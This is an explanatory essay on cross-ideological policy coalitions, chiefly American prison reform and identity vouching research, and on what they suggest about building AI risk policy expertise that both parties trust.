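# Cross-ideological policy coalitions in criminal justice, clean energy and biodefense, and what they offer AI risk policy

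## What is a cross-ideological policy coalition, and why would AI policy need one?

A cross-ideological policy coalition is an alliance of people who back the same measure while keeping their different ideologies and reasons. The best-known American example is prison reform. Conservatives, first in Texas and then in other states, supported shorter sentences and alternatives to prison. They argued that prisons are a costly government program and deserve the same conservative suspicion as any other. Progressive groups had long wanted many of the same changes on different grounds. Dagan and Teles (2015) recount in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* that by the start of the 2016 election cycle, both parties had endorsed a set of reform principles after decades of calling for harsher penalties. Such coalitions matter to AI policy because governments will need expert advice on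 AI whichever party is in power.

### Coalitions, centrist groups and bipartisan votes

Researchers at New America, a Washington think tank, call such alliances "transpartisan." Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016), in *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, contrast them with an older, centrist model. Under that model, experts who claim to be neutral study a problem and bring their findings to leaders in both parties, who strike a compromise and present it as above ideology. A cross-ideological coalition starts at the edges of the political spectrum. A libertarian or a progressive takes up an idea, someone at the other end of the spectrum arrives at it from a different worldview, and each recruits endorsers from their own side. Established centrist politicians are often the last to join. Supporters on the right can defend the measure as conservative and those on the left as liberal,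 so neither side has to present it as a partial defeat.

Cross-ideological coalitions begin with ideologues because, as Heather Hurlburt, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization*, the people who define orthodoxy in each camp now decide whether a politician may safely support something. Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, told Republican legislators that prison reform was conservative, which a neutral expert could not credibly do. Political scientists call this identity vouching, in which a trusted member of a group certifies that a new position is compatible with belonging to it. The same article describes a campaign against Pentagon spending in which left-wing opponents of militarism and right-wing opponents of big government lobbied for identical cuts.

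A bipartisan vote is different from a cross-ideological coalition, and much more common. Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, found that laws enacted during the last half-century drew, on average, 77 of 100 votes in the Senate and 78 percent of those in the House, and that polarization has hardly changed these figures. They also traced 312 priorities that majority parties set between 1985 and 2024. Of these, 152 became law, and only 14 percent of those successes came without significant support from the minority party. In more than half of the successes, the majority opened with a partisan proposal and then gave up contentious parts of it to win votes. Minority members can vote for such a bill because they find it acceptable, without sharing a cause with the majority or even knowing anyone on the other side. Votes from both parties are therefore weak evidence that a cross-ideological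 coalition supported a law.

These figures also cast some doubt on the claim that the centrist route has closed. Hurlburt, Teles and Schmitt point to bills that failed, on subjects including gun safety and immigration, while the vote totals cover only bills that passed, so the two accounts are not fully comparable. But Curry and Lee also find that Congress enacts at least as much legislation by volume as it did in the 1980s and 1990s, so ordinary bargaining evidently still works on many subjects. The argument for a cross-ideological coalition is probably strongest where one party treats opposition to a measure as part of its identity.

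### AI risk policy talent, and what "balanced" means

AI risk policy talent means people who can advise on, draft or carry out policy on severe harms from advanced AI, whether they work in government, think tanks or advocacy. Examples include a committee lawyer who can turn a worry about AI-assisted bioweapons into workable statutory text, and an engineer at a federal agency who can test a model for dangerous abilities.

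The supply of such people is balanced when each major political camp trusts some of them, so that expertise remains available after a change of government. Equal numbers are neither necessary nor sufficient. A field of a hundred specialists, half of them registered Republicans, would be unbalanced if Republican officials saw all hundred as aligned with the other side. A field that splits ninety to ten could be balanced, provided the ten are well respected among conservatives and can do the work.

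The need for a cross-ideological coalition is more pressing in the United States than in a country with a largely permanent civil service. A new president appoints thousands of officials, and committee staffs turn over when control of a chamber of Congress switches parties. Experts whom only one party trusts can expect to lose much of their access each time the other party wins.

The federal office that tests advanced AI models is one example. The Trump administration took over the AI Safety Institute in 2025, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and steered it toward "innovation" over "safety," according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Burns lasted four days, by that outlet's account. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director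 Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to the White House's discovery that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in the conservative Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reporting that the department simply chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still being onboarded.

If the Post's version is right, the obstacle was a former employer and not party registration, which is a reason to define balance by trust. The episode is limited evidence, though. Fall, the administration's own replacement, resigned within about three months, so partisan distrust is not the only reason the post becomes vacant. Keeping an office staffed also doesn't guarantee its independence. By November 2026 the center had yet another name, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there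 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Officials can also distrust whole networks of specialists. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described a senior technology adviser to President Biden, and the staff the adviser brought in, as tied to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Whether or not the complaint is fair, Republican officials who read such coverage have a reason to see those specialists as someone else's allies.

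More systematic evidence comes from citations. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined scientific papers that congressional committees and 121 ideological think tanks had cited at least twice in total. Sources on both the left and the right had cited only 6.7 percent of these papers, compared with about 14.1 percent expected if party made no difference. In computer science, the field closest to AI, the overlap was 20 to 25 percent of what chance would produce.

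The congressional documents run from 1995 to the start of 2021, before AI became a prominent national issue, and computer science covers much more than AI risk. Furnas and Wang also assigned each committee document to whichever party held the chamber, so a paper that a Democratic witness brought to a Republican-run hearing counts as a Republican citation. Still, the result fits the idea that expertise reaches policymakers through party channels. More encouragingly, think tank documents that cited papers used by both sides drew 36.9 percent more policy citations than comparable documents, and among right-of-center think tanks the difference was 65 percent. The study is correlational, so citing shared evidence may not have caused the additional citations.

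### Three cases and the institutions around them

Discussions of how this might work often cite three efforts to win support beyond an issue's usual backers. Right on Crime is a criminal justice campaign of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Ballotpedia's *Right on Crime* records that Marc Levin founded it in 2010, after a successful push in 2007 for rehabilitation programs as an alternative to more prison spending in Texas. In clean energy, several conservative groups promote low-carbon technology to Republicans. In *A Trusted Partner For Conservative Clean Energy*, one of these groups, ClearPath Action, advertises its in-house engineers and former regulators and offers fellows to work in policymakers' offices. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private body formed in 2014, brings together former officials to recommend defenses against biological threats.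 Its co-chairs are Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first secretary of homeland security, and Donna Shalala, a Democrat and former health secretary.

The three do not fit the definition equally well. Right on Crime supplied the conservative half of a coalition whose other half worked separately. ClearPath Action operates mainly within one party. The commission looks more like the older centrist model, since former officials from both parties signed one set of recommendations. These differences are part of the reason to compare them, because any of the three designs might offer a way to develop trusted experts.

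All of them work around certain features of American politics, most importantly the primary election, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. In a district that reliably favors one party, the primary is often the only contest that matters. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, citizens with the most extreme views are also the most likely to vote and give money. A Republican who backs something that looks Democratic can therefore lose the seat to another Republican. Much of what coalition builders do is protect politicians from such challenges.

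Members of Congress also hire their own staff, who read and draft bills and decide which outside experts get a meeting. After Republicans won the House in 1994, Speaker Newt Gingrich and other party leaders eliminated funding for independent sources of expertise that members had relied on, leaving members more dependent on ideological sources. Staff jobs also serve as training. Asha George, the biodefense commission's director, was once a subcommittee staff director on the House Committee on Homeland Security (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025).

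Think tanks, private institutes that produce policy research and proposals, fill much of the remaining gap. Alexander Furnas, in Northwestern University's *Northwestern Study Finds Science Used Differently by Policymakers in Different Parties* (2025), describes their influence in the United States as profound and unlike that in other democracies. Many are now politically aligned. Influence shifted from the Brookings Institution, which had ties to both parties, to the conservative Heritage Foundation, and liberals responded with the Center for American Progress. As a result, an analyst's employer now signals political allegiance, regardless of the analyst's own views.

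Tax and election law determine what each kind of organization may do. Most think tanks and foundations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They may publish research and train people, and public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying, but no 501(c)(3) organization may campaign for or against a candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. Advocacy nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may campaign if that is not their primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal* (2024). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give money directly to candidates or parties. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in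 Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can remain hidden.

A project with no legal status of its own needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages its money. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Sponsors Donors* page lists the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, as its fiscal sponsor. A donor who wants to develop experts can therefore use charitable money to pay for a fellowship or a research post, but not to help reelect a politician who takes the experts' advice.

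### Laws, party positions and people

When advocates call a coalition successful, they may mean that it passed a law, shifted a party's position, or produced people who can do the work. Coalitions often achieve some of these outcomes without the others, as in two of the cases Hurlburt and Polimedio examined.

The Common Core was a set of shared standards for American schools, developed by policy experts and centrist funders with support in both parties. Conservative media figures attacked it, left-wing activists then opposed it for their own reasons, and seven state legislatures overturned or suspended the standards. Despite this impressive legislative success, Hurlburt and Polimedio report no evidence that the opponents formed lasting organizations or even relationships across party lines. The two sides had opposed the standards separately, without agreeing on an alternative, and 42 states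 were still using them in 2016.

The Pentagon budget campaign had a more modest record. Its members take credit for rallying votes to hold defense spending under caps already in law, and spending fell for four years. After the Islamic State rose and Russia invaded Ukraine, defense hawks in both parties restored much of the money, so the campaign had not lastingly changed either party's position. But its organizers had also held retreats to build trust between left and right, and participants who met that way later worked together on surveillance, Syria and prison reform. The evidence for this comes largely from interviews with the participants, who have reason to think well of their own network, but it suggests the opposite of the Common Core result.

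Legislative success is weak evidence of talent because winning votes and building expertise take different kinds of effort. A bill can pass because a crisis frightened everyone, or because its sponsors dropped whatever the minority disliked. If Congress passed a law requiring federal tests of advanced AI models, the vote would show that enough members accepted the text, but not that the testing agency could find qualified staff or that the next administration would keep them. Conversely, a fellowship program might place capable people in both parties' offices for a decade without producing a statute.

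### The trouble with famous cases

Criminal justice reform is well known because it worked, and the attempt to recruit evangelical Christians to the climate cause is well known, at least among specialists, because it collapsed in public. Efforts that attracted a little funding, held some meetings and faded are much harder to find, which matters when drawing lessons for AI. Hurlburt and Polimedio attribute the success on prisons to several conditions, including falling crime, funders who gave their grantees years to build support, and the fact that neither party still needed the issue to hold its supporters together. These are all plausible causes, but with only one large success to examine, almost any feature of it can look like a cause. Some of the forgotten efforts may have had patient funders too.

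Hurlburt and Polimedio call the criminal justice coalition unique, so far, in the breadth of change it delivered. They say that most of the efforts they reviewed fell short of their promise, even where conditions seemed favorable. Organizers and think tank analysts had expected much more. In a 2017 article that New America (2017) excerpted, Hurlburt recalled that only a year earlier they had been predicting such coalitions on a growing range of issues.

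The literature also comes from a small group of authors. Teles co-wrote the Stanford article and the New America studies of both prison reform and evangelical climate activism, so several accounts that appear to corroborate one another share an author. He also sat on the steering committee of the project that produced the New America studies. That project had a partly practical purpose, since it also published a handbook for people who wanted to build such coalitions. None of this makes the histories wrong, and the authors report failures at length.

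## Do people change their minds when someone from their own side vouches for an idea?

Often they do, at least for a while. In experiments, Republicans accept more climate science when another Republican presents it, and students support welfare policies they would otherwise dislike once they learn their party backs them. But most of this research concerns voters, while identity vouching is mainly a theory about how political leaders change. David Dagan and Steven Teles set it out in *Prison Break* (2016), a book about why conservatives who had helped increase the American prison population began trying to reduce it.

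### How vouching works

Dagan and Teles acknowledge in *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015) that they took the term from a 2005 article on gun control by the legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and James Grimmelmann. Kahan and Braman argue that people judge evidence about a danger partly by what others like them believe, trusting sources who share their values and discounting sources from the opposing camp. More evidence therefore achieves little until listeners feel sure that accepting it won't set them against their own group.

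*Shifting the Culprit* (Dagan and Teles 2013), an early draft of the argument, describes how a movement comes to change its position. First, holding a position becomes part of belonging to one side. Harsh sentencing became part of being a conservative, so people who distrusted every other government agency made an exception for prisons and overlooked signs of failure. Then a few insiders with doubts try to persuade other leaders in private, relying on friendships that go back decades. Once enough of those leaders agree, they defend the new position publicly in the movement's own language. One organizer learned not to tell fiscal conservatives that alternatives to prison needed "investment," which many of them heard as a euphemism for spending, and talked instead about getting more safety for less money. Activists and legislators can then adopt the position without seeming to defect or having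 to admit an error, because they are applying an old principle to something the movement had overlooked.

In their book, Dagan and Teles argue that outsiders can help a movement redefine its own orthodoxy but "cannot manufacture" the change.

A credible insider isn't enough either. In 1999 John DiIulio, a conservative political scientist who had championed tough sentencing, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that two million prisoners were enough. Edwin Meese called for a review of mandatory sentences for minor drug crimes the same year. Conservatives largely ignored both men. Dagan and Teles attribute reform's later success to falling crime, a new generation of politicians more hostile to government, and a network that turned individual dissent into a shared position. They also stress that no core group in the Republican coalition had a major stake in long sentences, the way gun owners do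 in gun laws.

### Experiments on voters

Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on party labels. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), he reported giving 79 strongly partisan students an invented news article about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, housing help and college tuition. Others read about a harsh one that paid $250 and stopped after 18 months. He also varied which party's members of Congress supported the plan.

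Students' ratings of the plan depended on which party supported it, while the plan's generosity had no direct effect on either liberals or conservatives. On a seven-point scale, liberal students rated the plan 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservative students rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support.

In a second experiment, 54 liberal students preferred the generous plan to the harsh one when neither had a party label (4.75 to 3.31). With labels, they preferred a harsh Democratic plan (5.00) to a generous Republican one (3.20), and students who knew more about welfare were swayed just as much. A third experiment found the same reversal among 31 conservatives. The students denied that their party had much influence on them and said they had relied on the details of the policy and their own philosophy.

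These effects are very large, but the samples were small and the students read that 95 percent of a party's House members agreed. Someone vouching for an unfamiliar idea can rarely point to such unity, so Cohen's experiments resemble the end of a party's shift more than its beginning. Cohen also expected party labels to matter less on subjects such as abortion, where people already know what the issue means to their side.

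Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, came closer to testing a lone dissenter. They described the design in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). After a pilot with 970 people, they recruited 1,338 online participants, who all read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. One group read nothing more. The others also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Republicans and independents responded most to the Republican correction, which raised their view of how serious climate change is by as much as 15 percent more than the same information from a scientist.

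Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. If only shared identity mattered, the Democrat's correction should have worked better. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that the Republican statement persuades because it is rare and could hurt the speaker. They cite Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who lost his 2010 primary after advocating climate action. Similarly, students in Cohen's research gave higher ratings to plans that ran against the supporting party's usual ideology. If endorsements are credible because they are risky, each additional one may persuade fewer people as dissent becomes safer.

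Other researchers doubt that the effect is this strong. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) argues that earlier climate studies often failed to isolate the effect of messages about scientific consensus.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested conservative messengers in a field experiment published in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly assigned zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, in Missouri and Georgia, to receive online video ads or none. The speakers were an evangelical academic, a retired Air Force general, Inglis, and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. The campaign ran for a month in 2019, and people in the treated areas received an average of about seven videos. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, 540 of them Republicans.

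| Republicans agreeing that global warming | No advertisements | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| is real | 33% | 40% |
| is caused by humans | 19% | 29% |
| will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

These differences are large for a month of advertising, but the comparison group saw no videos, so the study can't separate the effect of conservative speakers from the effect of hearing about climate science. Democrats in the treated areas also scored six points higher on the first question and nine points higher on the second, which suggests the information accounted for part of the effect.

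Party cues may also be weaker in daily life than in experiments with invented articles. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that most people barely changed their policy views after seeing party positions in real news coverage. *Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) reports that clear information about a policy also weakens the party label's influence, but urging people to think harder does not.

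A change in factual belief may not alter what people want government to do. In *Fact-checks Can Counter Presidential Misinformation on Climate Change Despite Political Backfire*, corrections of Donald Trump's claims improved factual knowledge but did not change policy preferences. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, a technology that most voters know little about. Republicans' policy preferences hardly changed. Among Democrats, a source from their own party raised support for combining the technology with emissions cuts only from 62 to 65 percent.

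### Party cues and AI

Direct evidence on AI policy is limited. In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They measured support for government intervention and signatures on online petitions, and concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

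Copying the prison reformers' approach could backfire in AI policy. Vouching removes a position's partisan association, but many AI policies may not have one yet, and a prominent partisan endorsement could create it. The opportunity to avoid this may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan triggers affected early American AI policymaking that had appeared bipartisan.

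Polls provide some evidence, but not proof, that leaders' positions matter. Axios (2026) reported that 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats, and suggested that President Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring his own party. But younger voters lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs, which could also explain the gap. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, than with statements by the investor Marc Andreessen. Since the three men made different arguments, the survey can't show whether the speaker or the argument persuaded people.

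Two more experiments used chatbots as messengers. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans held short conversations with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, polarization fell, mainly because participants felt less warmly toward their party and saw a wider gap between its members' views and their own. Their positions on the issues barely changed. This suggests that a dissenting insider can weaken people's attachment to the group without persuading them of the idea, though a chatbot isn't a trusted leader. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people resist a chatbot's corrections more when they have reason to think it is politically biased, with no statistically significant difference between the parties.

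### From voters to legislators and experts

Dagan and Teles say that vouching targets activists and leaders more than the general public. They expect it to work even better on legislators than on ordinary citizens, because legislators have stronger ideological commitments, face more information than they can absorb, and already take cues from trusted colleagues on obscure issues. The argument is reasonable, but the voter experiments do not test it.

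Unlike anonymous survey respondents, legislators can also lose a primary over a wrong move, so they may welcome an insider's endorsement as protection without changing their minds. Rick Scott cited Right on Crime when opponents attacked his promise to reform Florida's prisons, but then showed more interest in privatizing prisons than in holding fewer people. John Kasich, campaigning for governor of Ohio, asked the same network for proposals suited to his state, and in 2011 Ohio passed a law sending some minor offenders to rehabilitation centers. Dagan and Teles count Kasich as a convert and Scott as someone who mostly wanted political protection. They add that the distinction fades once politicians come to see the new view as simply the conservative one.

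Political cover may be enough to pass a law, because a reluctant vote counts as much as an enthusiastic one. It is much less useful for producing experts, because a conservative lawyer deciding whether to specialize in AI risk has to weigh years of work and the opinion of future employers. None of these experiments measured whether an insider's endorsement leads anyone to take a job, learn a subject or stay in a field. Respected conservatives could probably make such a career safer, but the evidence for that would have to come from the histories of organizations.

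### Rival insiders and lasting effects

These experiments also don't show how long the effects last, because Cohen questioned students in the same sitting and Goldberg's team did not measure how long the advertisements' effects persisted. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that parties can move their supporters through actual reforms. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found that Finnish voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare cuts by their preferred parties. But a party in government has more authority than a few dissenters.

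People who dissent from their own side also have rivals within it. Benegal and Scruggs did, in effect, set one Republican against another, since every participant read a Republican's denial before the correction, but nobody answered the correction. In politics the other insider replies, and may be more powerful. Dagan and Teles expect allies to fight over what their shared values require, and they think resistance will be especially strong when a new position threatens the party's coalition. They say an evangelical campaign for climate action failed for this reason.

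Leading Republicans opposed prison reform in 2016, when Senators Tom Cotton and Ted Cruz tried to block a federal sentencing bill and Donald Trump campaigned on law and order. Before the election, Teles worried in an interview with the Federalist that heated coverage of crime was pushing conservatives back to their old positions. After it, he found it hard to deny that reformers had suffered a reversal, according to the summary in Cato Unbound's *The Politics of Prison* (2016). If people who vouch for an idea to their own side depend on the issue staying quiet, they are most vulnerable when the public starts paying attention.

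### Did Dagan and Teles interview only the converted?

Heather Schoenfeld, who studies criminal justice at Northwestern University, reviewed the book for the Washington Monthly. She noted that Dagan and Teles had spoken mainly to conservatives who already believed that mass incarceration violated their principles, which she thought might bias their interpretation. People who have changed sides may prefer to remember a change of heart rather than a budget calculation. Schoenfeld's own research in Florida suggested that the new orthodoxy had spread unevenly among the states.

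Dagan and Teles can answer part of this. Studying how people changed their minds requires interviewing those who did, and state laws provide a record that doesn't depend on memory. Their 2015 article lists six states that enacted reforms between 2007 and 2014, all with Republicans in control of both legislative houses. Their 2013 draft had already described Florida's governor as a doubtful convert.

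However, the laws don't show why legislators voted for them. The criminologist Peter Moskos, writing in Cato Unbound, suspected that the average Republican politician cared more about money than about morality. *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, a review in Reason, argued that the book explains how conservatives turned against prisons better than it explains why. It also argued that without the burden of prison costs, the same activism would have produced little beyond speeches.

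The timing of Texas's landmark reforms makes it unlikely that budget pressure alone was responsible, as Dagan and Teles argue. Texas passed them in 2007, when it had enough money to raise spending by 10 percent, and a similar jump in prison costs in the early 1990s had not led to such reforms. But this doesn't establish that vouching was the other cause, because crime had also fallen between the early 1990s and 2007. Interviews with conservatives who heard the same trusted leaders and still voted no would help distinguish these explanations.

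## How did religious and small-government conservatives come to lead on prison reform?

Religious and small-government conservatives came to prison reform separately. Some evangelical Christians got to know prisoners through ministry and concluded that the system was mistreating them. Anti-tax activists began to ask whether prisons were worth what they cost. A conservative think tank in Texas then gave both groups a successful example to cite and, in 2010, published a statement for them to sign.

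Conservatives were also able to lead because few Democrats wanted to. Dagan and Teles interviewed reformers for *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012), the Washington Monthly article that grew into *Prison Break*. They found that most Democrats were still terrified of looking soft on crime and would at best go along with reform if Republicans gave them political cover.

### From prison ministry to federal law

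Charles Colson, an aide to President Richard Nixon, went to prison in 1974 for his part in the Watergate scandal and had what he described as a religious transformation there. After his release he founded Prison Fellowship, which provides religious services and counseling to inmates and their families. Colson persuaded many evangelicals that prisoners deserved compassion. But he had not found a way to convince them that the justice system itself was flawed, and his organization's policy arm languished.

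Pat Nolan, whom he recruited to revive it, had been a Republican leader in the California State Assembly and had helped pass some of the country's harshest sentencing laws. In 1993 federal prosecutors charged Nolan with corruption, partly over campaign money linked to a shrimp-processing business that the FBI had invented for a sting. He maintained his innocence but took a plea deal and received a 33-month sentence for racketeering. Colson corresponded with him in prison, and Prison Fellowship offered him a job before his release.

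Nolan looked for allies among people who already trusted him, including evangelicals who admired Prison Fellowship and old friends from Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative activist group he had joined in his youth. He began by asking for advice from people such as David Keene, head of the American Conservative Union, and Richard Viguerie, a pioneer of conservative direct mail. Grover Norquist, who runs Americans for Tax Reform, joined the conversations, as did a Heritage Foundation analyst who studied the growth of federal criminal law. Soon they were meeting regularly. According to Schoenfeld's review of *Prison Break* in the Washington Monthly, Colson and Nolan also drew in Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, Michael Gerson, a speechwriter for George W. Bush, and the economist Glenn Loury.

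The religious members of this network believed that people who commit crimes are still made in God's image and can change. Tony Perkins, president of the Family Research Council, had doubted since his time as a guard in Louisiana that prison worked. He told Dagan and Teles that ministry made prisoners seem like real people to churchgoers, much as the anti-abortion movement had done for the unborn.

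Nolan began turning this sympathy into legislation with an issue in which evangelicals already had a stake, prisoners' religious freedom. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law protecting it, and Prison Fellowship campaigned for the replacement that Congress passed in 2000. The next bill was about prison rape. Michael Horowitz, a veteran of the Reagan administration who wanted a cause that would show conservatives' compassion, proposed penalizing states that failed to act and shaming wardens who resisted. He negotiated with the Justice Department and state prison officials while Nolan lobbied Congress. The bill's main Senate backers were Ted Kennedy, a Massachusetts liberal, and Jeff Sessions, a conservative former prosecutor from Alabama. Both houses passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act unanimously in 2003.

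Nolan then asked the same supporters to back the Second Chance Act of 2007, a harder request because conservatives could easily have dismissed it as a social program for criminals. The Act put federal money into "reentry" programs, which help released prisoners adjust to life at home and stay out of trouble. Rob Portman, then a Republican congressman from Ohio, championed it, and President Bush endorsed the idea in his 2004 State of the Union address. Liberal and conservative negotiators agreed to leave out any mention of funding for faith-based programs. According to Dagan and Teles, Nolan's allies trusted the resulting bill because of the earlier campaigns on religious freedom and prison rape.

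Neither act did much to reduce the number of people going to prison. They mattered more as practice for evangelical leaders, who got used to defending prisoners in public and working with liberals on a bill without losing standing among conservatives.

### Treating prisons as a government program

Libertarians at the Cato Institute and Reason magazine had opposed the drug war for years, but mainstream conservatives regarded them as eccentric. Norquist had more success by applying the movement's usual suspicion of government spending to prisons. He told a Washington audience in 2011 that spending more on schools doesn't necessarily produce more education, and that the same is true of defense and fighting crime.

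Norquist also argued, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Taking on Crime*, that it was up to conservatives to make this case "because nobody else can do it." He thought their record of being tough on crime gave them credibility.

Reason's review of *Prison Break* offers a less flattering explanation. It argues that drug problems in Republican states led to reform there, because conservatives reconsidered laws they had designed for other people once those laws caused havoc at home. This could well explain some of the later votes, but it fits the early reforms less well, because Nolan was recruiting evangelicals in the 1990s and the Texas legislature acted in 2007 on a forecast of how many prison beds the state would need.

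### A Texas think tank hires a crime analyst

The Texas Public Policy Foundation began work in 1989 as a research institute devoted to limited government and free markets. In 2005, with money from Tim Dunn, an oilman on its board, it created a Center for Effective Justice and put Marc Levin, an Austin lawyer three years out of law school, in charge. Levin had clerked for a federal appeals judge and, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Marc Levin*, had been a state vice chairman of the Young Conservatives of Texas. In the foundation's *TPPF Moves into Criminal Justice Issues*, its president, Brooke Rollins, credited him with "a fresh perspective" on criminal justice but did not present him as a specialist, and he would learn the subject on the job.

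In its first year, the small center testified to legislative committees 11 times and held three events, which drew 250 people, including legislators and judges, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Step by Step* (2005). It also worked closely with the Texas branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so left and right cooperated in Texas from the start. In 2007 the Texas Legislature honored Levin in the same resolution as Ana Yanez Correa, who ran the Texas Criminal Justice Coalition, a reform group that stressed civil and human rights.

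### Why Texas didn't build the prisons

The legislators in charge were Jerry Madden, a Republican with no background in prisons, and John Whitmire, an experienced Democrat. Madden became chairman of the House Corrections Committee in 2005. By his account, Speaker Tom Craddick, also a Republican, told him not to build new prisons because they cost too much. Madden and Whitmire concluded that too many people were failing probation and too many former prisoners were returning to prison. The legislature passed their first probation bill that year, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it.

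In January 2007, Texas's nonpartisan budget board projected that the state would need about 17,000 more prison beds by 2012. The beds would cost $2 billion or more, according to *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009), a report by the Council of State Governments Justice Center, which had analyzed the state's prison data for legislators. The prison department asked for $523 million over two years to expand, plus $184 million to rent space in county jails.

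*Alternatives to More Prisons Promote Public Safety, Restorative Outcomes, and Fiscal Responsibility* (Levin 2007) argued that the state was filling its prisons with people who didn't need to be there. Each year probation departments sent 12,000 people to prison for breaking supervision rules, such as by missing a meeting or failing a drug test, without committing a new crime. They served an average of two and a half years. Another 1,800 prisoners had won parole but were waiting, sometimes for a year, to start a treatment course that the parole board required. A day in prison cost the state $49.40 and a day on parole $3.15. Two proposed prisons with 4,000 beds would cost $377 million to build and another $600 million to run for ten years, and the state was already 3,000 guards short.

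Levin kept these proposals well within conservative limits. He wrote that Texas should not hesitate to imprison violent offenders, and that it would free beds for them by granting earlier release to people convicted of drug possession. If the savings fell short, he recommended renting more jail space and removing legal caps on private prisons.

Texas law also kept the state's leaders from ignoring the choice between building prisons and diverting people from them, because as prisons approach capacity, officials need certification from the governor and the attorney general to take in more inmates. Republicans controlled the whole state government by then, and one observer told Dagan and Teles that they had little interest in competing with one another to be tougher. Madden and Whitmire believe Perry dropped his opposition at least partly because of a meeting they held with him before the session.

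In May 2007 the legislature turned down the new prisons and put $241 million into treatment and alternatives to prison. This table shows the main residential and prison-based programs, using the CSG Justice Center's figures.

| Program | Added funding | Planned size | Open by January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure drug treatment, mainly for people on probation | $63.1 million | 1,500 beds | 704 |
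| Other residential treatment for people on probation | $32.2 million | 800 beds | 752 |
| Short-stay detention for breaking supervision rules | $28.7 million | 1,400 beds | 309 |
| Prison treatment for drunk drivers | $22.2 million | 500 beds | 500 |
| Intensive drug treatment in prison | $21.7 million | 1,000 places | 1,000 |
| Halfway houses for people on parole | $5.6 million | 300 beds | 200 |

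Over the next two years the prison population grew by 529 people, compared with a forecast of 5,141. The number of people returned to prison from parole fell by a quarter, and the parole board approved more releases. Returns from probation, the problem Madden and Whitmire had started with, rose slightly in number but fell as a share of people on probation. Local opposition delayed some treatment centers, even in liberal Austin. Because fewer than a quarter of the new detention beds had opened, changes in how parole officials treated rule-breakers probably account for much of the early improvement.

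The savings are harder to measure. The CSG Justice Center calculated that the adopted two-year budget cost $443.9 million less than the prison department's request. Right on Crime now claims that Texas saved $4 billion and closed 11 prisons. Such estimates depend heavily on what would have happened without the reforms, and Levin warned in 2007 that the official forecast was "likely overstated," because returns from probation were already falling when the board made it. Texas did avoid a large building program, but the widely quoted $2 billion was the cost of meeting a forecast that might not have fully come true.

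### Who founded Right on Crime, and when?

Published accounts disagree about the origins of the Right on Crime campaign. Schoenfeld's review credits Nolan and dates it to 2011. The campaign's own *Media Resources* traces its conception to 2007. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reproduced by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, reported that Levin's center adopted a formal platform in early 2010 and then took its campaign national.

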